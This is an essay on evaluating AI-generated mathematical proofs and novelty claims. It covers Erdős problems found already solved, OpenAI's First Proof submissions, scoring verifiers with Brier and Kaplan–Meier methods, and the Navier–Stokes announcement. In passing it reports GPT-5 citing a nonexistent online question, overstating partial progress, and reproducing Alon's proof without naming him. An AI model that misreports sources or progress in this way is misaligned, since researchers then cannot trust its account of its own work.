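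Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post then disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. The Decoder also faulted Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

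The search itself was careful. Sawhney and Sellke described it a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, including Weil. They gave GPT-5 a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. They ran many searches in parallel and used GPT-5 again to filter the responses.

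They list ten problems with published solutions and ten more with noteworthy partial results. For one of the first ten, problem 883, the published solution covers only the second part. They never saw GPT-5 invent a reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. The project also produced some new mathematics. GPT-5 contributed an idea for problem 848 that, together with suggestions from commenters on the site, settled the problem.

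This account appears in a chapter called "Deep literature search", and nothing in it supports Weil's version. OpenAI likewise credited GPT-5 with "conceptual literature search" in its summary of the case studies, and said that the model does not solve scientific problems autonomously.

### What "open" means on erdosproblems.com

Bloom, the website's owner, warns on the pages of open problems that the status reflects his current belief and that papers he doesn't know of may solve the problem. He advises readers to search the literature themselves before spending much effort on it. Sawhney and Sellke write that the "open" label means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it.

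As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", could describe hundreds of other papers.

Some solutions are hard to find even for someone who knows the field. Problem 515 is whether, for every non-polynomial entire function *f*, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*(*z*)|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper settles this without mentioning Erdős or his problem. The paper is about subharmonic functions, which include log |*f*| and are functions whose value at the centre of a circle never exceeds their average around it.

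Christian Pommerenke gave the solution to problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems of a 1961 paper. Even the paper's published review does not mention it. Most of the proof is in another of his papers, written in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

Someone who finds such a source still has to check that it answers the question. The function log |*f*| goes to minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, so the 1984 theorem applies to problem 515 only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows this. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely to confirm that it does.

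Sometimes a published result answers a problem only after a further deduction. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem that gives a partial answer in this way. The problem asks for a graph with infinite chromatic number in which every set of *m* vertices contains at least (½ − ε)*m* vertices with no edges between them. The theorem supplies a graph in which every set of *m* vertices contains (1 − ε)*m* vertices that form a two-colourable subgraph. The larger colour class has at least half of those vertices, which is enough. A search report like this is a short candidate proof, and a verifier can misjudge it.

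The label "open" is probably least reliable for the problems that AI systems solve most easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that AI-generated solutions so often turn out to be already known because they are so simple that nobody would have noticed if a human had found them. Such a solution might appear only as a remark or a special case of a larger theorem. A famous problem like the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't carry this risk, since news of a proof would have spread.

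### Later cases in 2025 and 2026

Problem 707 also attracted attention in 2025. Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem, so a search limited to papers that cite Erdős's question would have missed it. Feng and colleagues describe Hall's counterexample as an offhand example and note that AI played no part in finding it.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained with GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously before any human. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that a few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled it. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked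 the site's users to search the literature more thoroughly. Aletheia had already found the published solution in its sweep earlier that month, but Google DeepMind had not yet released the results.

More cases followed in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a counterexample for problem 397, the same simple one that Aletheia had found in December. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one set in 2012 for candidates for China's olympiad team. Problem 281 already had a published solution, though the AI-generated argument differed from it.

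| Problem | Year of the claim | What the AI systems did | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 707 | 2025 | Nothing towards finding the counterexample | An example published in 1947 |
| 1026 | 2025 | Helped with a solution announced as new | An existing result that made it redundant |
| 333 | 2025 | Aletheia found the solution in print; GPT-5.2 later wrote a proof | Erdős's own paper of 1977 |
| 397 | 2026 | Rediscovered a counterexample, twice | A Chinese olympiad selection problem from 2012 |
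| 281 | 2026 | Reached the result by a different route | An existing solution |

### How Aletheia's nine new solutions became four

Google DeepMind's team searched the literature before publishing the Aletheia results, and the search was the longest and hardest part of the project. At one point, the team counted nine novel autonomous solutions. That number fell during the search, again after the team showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after the paper became public. Every reduction happened because a solution was already in the literature, not because a proof contained an error.

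Problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051 remain. Aletheia solved 652 by an immediate reduction to published results and only partly answered 654 and 1040. Feng and colleagues describe even these four as an upper bound on novelty, since they think it plausible that people had already found all four solutions and not thought them worth publishing.

Aletheia found five of the other nine correct solutions stated explicitly in the literature. It wrote the other four itself, and human auditors later found independent solutions to those problems in print. For problem 1089, the published solution was a remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they were answering Erdős's question.

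To tell the two groups apart, the team read Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the published solution. The logs can show that the system opened a paper, but not that it learned an argument in training, which the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

### Tao's public record

Terence Tao's wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems covers literature searches and new proofs, partial and full solutions, and varying amounts of AI assistance, so the totals depend heavily on which of these are counted. In early 2026, Scientific American reported from the wiki that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mostly through literature search. In many other cases, language models had combined existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two, a model had constructed an original proof with little human input.

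Feng and colleagues drew up their own list at about the same time and counted eight full and two partial solutions as novel and autonomous. The eight include one for problem 281, although the group acknowledges that a solution to that problem was already in print. The solution they counted is a new proof of an old result, so it counts only if the list is of new proofs rather than newly solved problems.

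When Tao announced the solution of problem 728 in January 2026, he said that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt. As far as he knew, nobody had published the result before, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. He warned that for most problems AI had solved earlier, someone had later found an existing solution in the literature.

Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, report more specifically that the proof of 728 appears to draw on earlier work by Carl Pomerance, as do those of 401 and 729. It is hard to say how close an earlier argument must be before a proof stops being new.

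Tao has since stepped away from the Erdős community to concentrate on his work, according to Quanta Magazine, but people still use the record. At least one newer catalogue of AI mathematics imports the wiki's full solutions after checking each against Bloom's site. This is a sensible way to catch transcription errors, but it will miss any old solution that Bloom doesn't know about.

The underlying database, which Bloom and Tao maintain, is also still changing. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives a total of 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were open or unresolved, and records Lean solutions for 318 of them.

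### How an old solution affects the verifier's score

If a solution was already in the literature, a verifier can be right that it is valid but wrong that it is new, so a tester should score the two judgments separately. Of the 200 responses with a definite mark in the Aletheia sweep, 6.5% solved the intended problem, but only 2% (four) did so in a way that still appears to be new.

An old paper can also settle an uncertain verdict on validity, because it gives the tester a reference proof after the verifier has judged the candidate. How much it settles depends on what the paper contains.

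| What turns up in print | Verdict that the proof is valid | Verdict that the result is new |
|---|---|---|
| The same argument | Confirmed, if the published proof is sound | Wrong |
| A different proof of the same statement | Still unchecked, though the statement is true | Wrong about the result, perhaps right about the method |
| A disproof of the statement | Wrong | No longer relevant |
| A similar result by a similar method | Unchanged | Open to argument |

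Problem 281 belongs in the second row. The published solution shows that the theorem is true, but someone still has to check the AI-generated argument to know whether it is valid. Without that check, a verifier that accepts every proof of a true theorem would look perfect.

If somebody finds an old solution to one of the 488 problems for which Aletheia returned nothing promising, a mathematician could also compare it with any drafts that the verifier rejected, which would be quicker than judging them without a reference proof. But the sample would be biased towards problems that were easy enough for somebody to have solved already.

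### When a model has seen the proof before

A rediscovered proof is also a poor test of how a verifier handles new mathematics. If the prover learned the argument in training, the candidate may be a close copy of a polished, published proof. If the verifier learned it too, it may accept the candidate because it resembles that proof, without checking the steps. The verifier's score on these problems would then overstate its accuracy on problems that are really open.

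Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan found an example of this when they asked GPT-5 about a question they had been curious about for years. Given *n* points, a clique is any two or more of them, together with all the edges between them. A parity check is a chosen set of edges, and a clique fails the check if it contains an odd number of the chosen edges. The question is how many checks are needed for every clique to fail at least one. For three points, one check consisting of all three edges is enough, because each two-point clique contains one edge and the full triangle contains three.

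A simple random argument shows that roughly *n* checks are enough in general. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that this was the best possible, one of which cited a nonexistent online question. When the two researchers challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant, correct proof that at least ⌊*n*/2⌋ checks are necessary. The researchers found a matching construction themselves, so the exact answer is ⌊*n*/2⌋.

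They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same bound almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to his. The conversation doesn't show whether the model had memorised the proof or derived it again, but Bubeck and colleagues think it reproduced Alon's argument without identifying its source.

When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the right bound and named Alon's paper. A model may therefore reproduce a proof when asked to solve a problem, but identify the source only when asked to look for one. The novelty check should be run in a fresh session, with a prompt that asks for earlier work rather than a proof.

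A researcher could test whether a verifier relies on recognizing the theorem by planting an error in the old proof. If the verifier misses this error but catches similar ones in unfamiliar proofs, it is probably too likely to accept proofs of theorems it recognizes.

### Testing a novelty check with hidden sources

Problems that looked open and turned out to be solved are good material for testing a novelty check, because the tester knows that there is something to find. Nobody seems to have published such a test for research-level mathematics, but it could work as follows:

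1. Collect problems whose published solutions mathematicians overlooked for years. Include sources that people found without a language model.
2. Rewrite each problem without its number, and block the pages that connect it to its source, such as Bloom's site, its forum and news reports. Leave the source itself available.
3. Tell the system that the problem is listed as open, and ask it to look for a solution.
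4. Count a success only if the system names a source that settles the problem and explains why. A mathematician confirms this.
5. Mix in problems that have no published solution, and count how often the system claims to have found one.

The recall of the novelty check is the share of hidden sources that the system finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. It would be useful to report recall separately for papers that mention Erdős, papers that use different vocabulary, remarks inside longer proofs, and papers in other languages, because a system might find nearly all the papers that mention Erdős and almost none of the remarks.

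Blocking web pages does not remove what a model learned in training. Sawhney and Sellke pointed out in 2025 that the site's problem numbers did not help in finding literature from before 2024, because Bloom had only recently assigned them. Their list of ten and the discussion around it have since become public, so a newer model may have learned from these pages that a particular paper solves problem 515. The tester should use either a model trained before the discovery or sources that came to light after the model was trained.

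Using only sources that GPT-5 found would make the test too easy for GPT-5 and for similar models, which may search in the same way. The 1977 paper on problem 333 is a useful addition if a person found it by reading. The test can't include sources that nobody has found yet, which are presumably the hardest to find, so the measured recall will tend to be too high.

It is also hard to guarantee that a problem has no published solution. The First Proof organisers tried their first batch of questions on language models to check that no answers were available, but a solution to Martin Hairer's problem still turned up online. According to Scientific American, he had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which the Wayback Machine had archived.

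### What a search that finds nothing establishes

After the October searches, Bloom, Tao and others also began posting unsuccessful searches on the website. Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature. The strength of this evidence depends on the search's recall and on how likely a published solution was before the search.

Sawhney and Sellke's October searches found ten published solutions, and Aletheia's sweep in December led to nine more. All nine were for problems numbered 1105 or lower, and Bloom's list had 1,105 problems at the end of October. If all nine problems were on the list at the time of the October searches, the recall of those searches was at most 53% (10 of 19). It could be lower, because more old solutions may turn up, or somewhat higher if Bloom added a few of the nine problems after the searches.

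Write *h* for the probability, before the search, that a solution is in print, and *s* for the recall of the search. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a solution is nevertheless in print is

$$P(\text{in print}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s)+(1-h)}$$

For a problem picked at random from the open list, *h* seems to be small. The October and December searches together found published solutions to 19 of roughly 700 problems, or about 3%. But *h* is much larger for a problem that an AI system has just solved. Aletheia wrote its own correct solution, at least in part, for eight problems, and four of these already had a published solution.

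| Recall of the search | Chance of a missed solution, random open problem (*h* = 3%) | Chance of a missed solution, problem an AI system has just solved (*h* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 5% |

The same empty search is therefore strong evidence in one case and rather weak evidence in the other. The 50% figure comes from only eight problems, and their list is full of obscure questions, so the figure would be much too high for a famous conjecture. But it explains how an announcement can be wrong even after an honest search.

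Repeated searches with the same model and prompt may all miss the same German paper. It is probably better to search with different models and also ask a specialist, who may remember an old remark that no search phrase would retrieve.

Two different searches of the same list would also give a rough estimate of how many old solutions both had missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 10 old solutions, the other finds 9, and 6 of them are the same. The second search found 6 of the first search's 10, which suggests that its recall is 60%, so there should be about 15 solutions in total. Together the searches found 13, so they missed about two. If both tend to miss the same obscure papers, the number missed will be higher.

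Sawhney and Sellke's results can't be combined with Aletheia's in this way, because the site had already marked the October finds as solved when Aletheia ran. Combining them would require running both searches on the same dated copy of the open list.

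## Recording verdicts now and scoring them later

Delayed ground truth is evidence about correctness that arrives after a verifier has given its verdict. It can be an error that a specialist finds, a later formalization, or an old paper that turns up a year after the verdict. To use this evidence, a tester has to record the verdicts now and score them later.

### A record that nobody can adjust

The procedure has six steps:

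1. Fix the verifier. Write down the model version, the prompts, the number of checks and the rule that combines them. A new version gets a new record.
2. List every claim before running the verifier, including those it may reject.
3. Store the exact text of each candidate proof, the verifier's verdict and its stated probability that the proof is correct. Do this before any outside review.
4. Publish the record with a timestamp.
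5. Define what evidence will settle each claim, and who will decide.
6. Score the record on dates chosen in advance, such as one, two and five years later, and report every claim, settled or not.

A tester may want to keep the verdicts secret for a while, because referees who know that a verifier accepted a proof may read it less critically. In that case the tester can publish a hash of the record. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. When the tester releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the verdicts are the original ones. (The file should include some random text. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every plausible list of verdicts and see which one matches.)

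Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) protected their own answers in a similar way in *First Proof*. They posted encrypted solutions to the first batch of ten questions on 5 February 2026 and released the readable versions on 13 February.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. Problem 3 of that batch asks whether there is a non-trivial Markov chain, a random process that moves between states, whose long-run probabilities are given by certain formulas with free parameters. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026), which contains the company's ten attempts, answered that the question was badly posed, because one choice of parameters gives "probabilities" of −1/17 and 18/17. That objection to the literal wording is fair, but it doesn't supply the chain. Unless people decide beforehand whether such an answer counts, they will decide when they already know who benefits.

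Dated records are also useful for individual objections. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project to formalize part of a major result about quantum entanglement and computation. For each suspected gap, contributors kept a note identifying the step in question and a minimal testable claim or counterexample. They opened 25 notes between 29 April and 12 June 2026 and closed the last by 23 June. Nine were false alarms, 13 led to repairs in the formalization, and three led to corrections of formal theorem statements. Thus 16 of the 25 objections (64%) were justified, although the notes cover only 20 distinct suspicions.

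### Scoring stated probabilities

A verifier that gives a probability of 51% and one that gives 99% have both accepted the proof, but the second should lose more if the proof is flawed. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, does this. Write *pᵢ* for the stated probability that proof *i* is correct, and *oᵢ* for the outcome, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is flawed. For *N* claims, the score is

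$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Here is an invented record of four claims.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Correct | 0.0025 |
| B | 80% | Flawed | 0.64 |
| C | 60% | Correct | 0.16 |
| D | 10% | Flawed | 0.01 |

The penalties add up to 0.8125, so the Brier score is about 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 the verifier would have scored by answering 50% every time. But claim B accounts for most of the total. If B had been correct, the score would have been 0.05, so four claims are far too few to judge a verifier.

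The score gives no reason to exaggerate. If a verifier believes that a proof has a probability *q* of being correct but states *p*, its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

A low Brier score can mean very little when correct proofs are rare. If 1 candidate in 100 is correct, a program that answers 1% every time without reading the proofs scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0. A tester should compare the verifier with this program on the same claims and report the penalties for accepted proofs separately.

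### OpenAI's first-batch submissions

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems in First Proof's first batch and shared its attempts at midnight Pacific time, at the start of 14 February 2026. In a post quoted by The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company thought six of the attempts, on problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. The same day, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported potential holes in at least one of those six.

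On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the claim for problem 2. It credited First Proof's official commentary and "further community analysis", but did not name a person or identify the faulty step. The error therefore went uncorrected for at most six days after publication.

Problem 2 is about representations of matrix groups over a field such as the *p*-adic numbers. The solver has to find one function *W* that works for every representation in a certain class. For each representation, there must be a second function, *V*, that makes a certain integral nonzero. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University, who posed the problem, wrote the official commentary. It is about an attempt by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, not OpenAI's submission. ChatGPT tried to choose *V* so that the quantity under the integral was constant wherever it wasn't zero, which would have made the integral obviously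 nonzero.

Nelson explained that no such *V* exists. If *z* is a number of *p*-adic size 1, then multiplying a matrix *k* by *z* changes *V* only by a factor of absolute value 1:

$$V(zk)=\omega(z)\,V(k),\qquad |\omega(z)|=1$$

So *V* can't be 1 at *k* and 0 at *zk*. OpenAI's attempt uses the same kind of function, known as a Howe vector. It describes *V* as 1 on a small set of matrices and 0 on others, including multiples of matrices in the set. It cites a published paper for this description. Nelson's objection therefore seems to apply to OpenAI's proof too.

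A month later, Howlett (2026) reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the other five proofs appeared to be correct. If they all are, the precision of OpenAI's verdicts was 5 out of 6, or 83%. With so few proofs, the true figure could be as low as 42%, at 95% confidence.

It is also unclear whose precision this is. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, used ChatGPT to help check the proofs, asked the model to expand some passages after expert feedback, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The model was still in training and improved during the week. It solved problems 9 and 10 first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more later. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers kept no clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI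 admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The result is evidence about a week of work by several models and people, and nobody can run that combination again on new proofs.

A few small changes would have made the exercise much more informative. OpenAI could have stated a probability for each proof, since a "high chance" might mean 70% or 99%. For problem 2, 70% would have earned a penalty of 0.49 and 99% a penalty of 0.98. OpenAI could also have given verdicts on the other four attempts, several of which were still under review on 20 February. If it had marked them as probably wrong and one had turned out to be right, that would have been evidence about recall. Finally, it could have published a hash of its verdicts a day earlier. The verdicts and the official solutions became public at almost the same time, and the hash would have removed any doubt about which came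 first.

OpenAI deserves credit for correcting the record, but a tester should score the original verdict because a user would have relied on it. The correction came quickly for reasons that don't apply to open problems. Specialists were waiting for the answers, and Nelson had his own solution and had already written down why a tempting shortcut fails.

### Why silence is not confirmation

Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem lasted much longer, from 1879 until Heawood refuted it in 1890.

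Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe colours the rest of the map with four colours and then has to free one of them for this region. To do so, he swaps two colours, say red and green, along an entire connected chain of regions in those colours. A single swap never gives adjacent regions the same colour, but when the region has five neighbours, Kempe sometimes makes two swaps at once. Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which either swap works alone, but the two together give adjacent regions the same colour.

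Experts knew the proof well, and it concerned one of the best-known puzzles in mathematics. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, which stood until Julius Petersen found a flaw in it in 1891.

A tester who took ten years without a reported error as confirmation would have marked Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem as correct in 1889. Waiting for someone to settle the theorem wouldn't have exposed the flaw, because the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

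A lack of reported errors is even weaker evidence for a proof that few people have read. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Howlett that the models in First Proof's first batch had solved perhaps eight problems between them but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Howlett adds that AI models may bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. No one will ever read most of these pages carefully, so a lack of reported errors in them is no evidence that they are correct. The same is true of many of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

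Two tempting ways to deal with unsettled claims both distort the error rate. Suppose a verifier has accepted 100 proofs, 20 of them flawed, so the true error rate among accepted proofs is 20%. The table shows the error rate a tester would calculate after a year, depending on which proofs experts have settled.

| Settled after one year | Error rate if the tester drops unsettled claims | Error rate if the tester counts them as correct | Range if they could go either way |
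|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 20 flawed proofs, 8 of the 80 correct ones | 56% | 10% | 10% to 92% |
| 2 of the 20 flawed proofs, 40 of the 80 correct ones | 5% | 2% | 2% to 60% |

The first row is plausible because an expert can refute a proof by finding one false step but must check every step to confirm a proof. The second row could happen if experts read only the most promising proofs. A tester usually doesn't know which row is closer to the truth. The ranges in the last column are wide, but they are the only ones that contain the true rate in both cases.

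The same approach works for the Brier score. A fifth claim in the earlier record, with a stated probability of 90% and no outcome yet, would add a penalty of 0.01 if the proof is correct or 0.81 if it is flawed. The score for all five claims would then be either 0.16 or 0.32. Reporting only the 0.20 for the four settled claims would hide the possibility that the verifier has made another confident mistake.

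"Unsettled" also covers several different situations. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. They distinguish a confirmed error from a gap that someone still has to fill, an omission that readers can easily repair, and a check too shallow to support any judgment. They found no surviving confirmed error in any principal result, but three of the ten had only one review each.

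The result in chapter 8 shows why the last category is useful. One reviewer recommended minor revisions and another recommended major ones, because some of the analysis was too compressed to check. Neither had found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki record the verification as incomplete, which is better than averaging the two recommendations. (They are assessing reviews from their own project, so an outside audit would carry more weight.)

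Later research can settle part of a claim. Chapter 7 claims to prove that certain problems about lattices and codes are hard to solve even approximately, and a mathematician named Song has since claimed stronger versions. If Song's theorems are correct and use the same definitions, OpenAI's conclusions follow from them, but OpenAI's proofs could still be invalid.

### Using time under scrutiny

Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They don't know how long these patients will live, but they know that each has survived so far. Survival analysis uses that partial information instead of discarding it.

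For proofs, the event of interest is a confirmed error. Suppose that of 100 accepted proofs, 60 have been public for two years and 40 for one. Readers find errors in 10 proofs during their first year, six in the older group and four in the newer one. During the second year, they find errors in six of the remaining 54 older proofs. The simple error rate is 16%, but this treats the other 36 newer proofs as if they had already survived two years.

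The Kaplan–Meier method instead calculates the chance of surviving each period among the proofs that people could observe during it, and multiplies the results:

$$S(2)=\left(1-\frac{10}{100}\right)\left(1-\frac{6}{54}\right)=0.9\times 0.889=0.80$$

So about 20% of the proofs should have a confirmed error within two years. This assumes that the newer proofs will do as well in their second year as the older ones did, which is doubtful if the AI system that wrote them or the verifier that accepted them has changed.

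A confirmed proof should stay in the calculation as one that will never fail. If the tester removed it at the date of confirmation, the formula would treat it as just as likely to fail later as the unconfirmed proofs.

How time is measured matters more than the formula. Calendar time is a poor measure because a proof can sit in an archive for two years without being read. Counting the specialists who have read each proof and tracking which parts they checked would be better, but most readers don't record this. Even with good records, the method estimates how many errors readers will find, not how many there are. The curve could stay flat for ten years while the error in a proof like Kempe's goes undetected.

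### Testing on papers that were later withdrawn

Waiting to score verdicts can take years, so some researchers test verifiers on papers whose authors have already withdrawn or corrected them. They give the verifier the original version and see whether it finds the error. Because the error is already known, they can score the verdict immediately.

A verifier shouldn't lose points for accepting papers that authors withdrew because of plagiarism, duplicate submission or disputes over credit, so the scoring should exclude them. For a paper with a known error, the best control is its corrected version. A verifier that rejects the original for the right reason and accepts the correction has probably understood the error. Papers without corrections are a poor control, because some contain errors that nobody has reported.

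*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presented SPOT, a test built from 83 published papers in several sciences, which contained 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among those 91. The second figure may be a little too low, since some of the other reported errors could have been real ones that the authors never corrected. o3 is now an old model, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current verifiers.

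The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging, but it comes from a different kind of test. In 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found mistakes that the company's own reviewers had missed, so it probably wasn't recalling a published correction, though the test doesn't provide a detection rate.

Memory is a serious problem with older papers because a model's training data may include the withdrawal notice, the corrected version, an online discussion of the error, or a later paper that mentions the gap. The model may then name the flawed lemma without having checked its proof. First Proof's first batch may already be affected, which would explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's perfect score in Sun's test.

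The cleanest remedy is to turn off web search and use only errors that became public after the model's training ended. This leaves few papers, and the next model may have seen those errors in training. A tester could also compare detection rates for errors announced before and after training ended. A much lower rate for the later errors would suggest that the model was relying on memory.

Even a well-designed backward test contains only errors that somebody eventually found. These are probably easier to spot than errors everybody has missed, so the measured detection rate will tend to be too high.

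Errors in extracted text can also mislead a verifier. One early review of OpenAI's August results objected that a formula in chapter 6 had the wrong condition. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the software used to extract text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Old papers, which may exist only as scans, must be especially prone to such errors, so testers should check objections against the original page before scoring them.

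### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved that same day, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another AI model then spent 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean.

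Mathematicians believe the 166-page manuscript is technically correct. But James Maynard of Oxford told NPR two weeks later that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, which suggests that few people could yet vouch for every step. On 21 September, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to help review and share its mathematical results. The group includes Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014.

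Hansen's team showed that the Lean code and the manuscript contain different arguments, so "the Navier–Stokes proof is correct" combines at least three claims. A record of verdicts needs a separate entry for each.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean code proves its formal statement | OpenAI reports a complete formalization | Several independent checkers accept the code, and it uses only Lean's standard axioms |
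| The formal statement is the prize problem | Hansen thinks the code solves the problem | Specialists compare every definition with the official description |
| The 166-page manuscript is a valid proof | Mathematicians believe it is technically correct | Specialists check all of it, or someone formalizes the argument it actually contains |

The Clay Institute's official description, written by Charles Fefferman, contains four statements, and a proof of any one solves the problem. Two assert that smooth solutions always exist, either in all of space or in a periodic setting, and the other two assert that they can break down. The breakdown statements allow a smooth external force on the fluid that meets certain conditions. A formal statement that left out one of these conditions might be much easier to prove, so the second comparison takes some care.

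The prize would be a poor test of the result. The Clay Institute can't award it before September 2028 because of its two-year waiting period. International Business Times also reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money, so the lack of an award in 2029 would not be evidence against the proof.

A tester could record a probability for each of the three claims today and score them in September 2027 and September 2028. If a language model has judged the manuscript, only the third claim can show whether the model was right.
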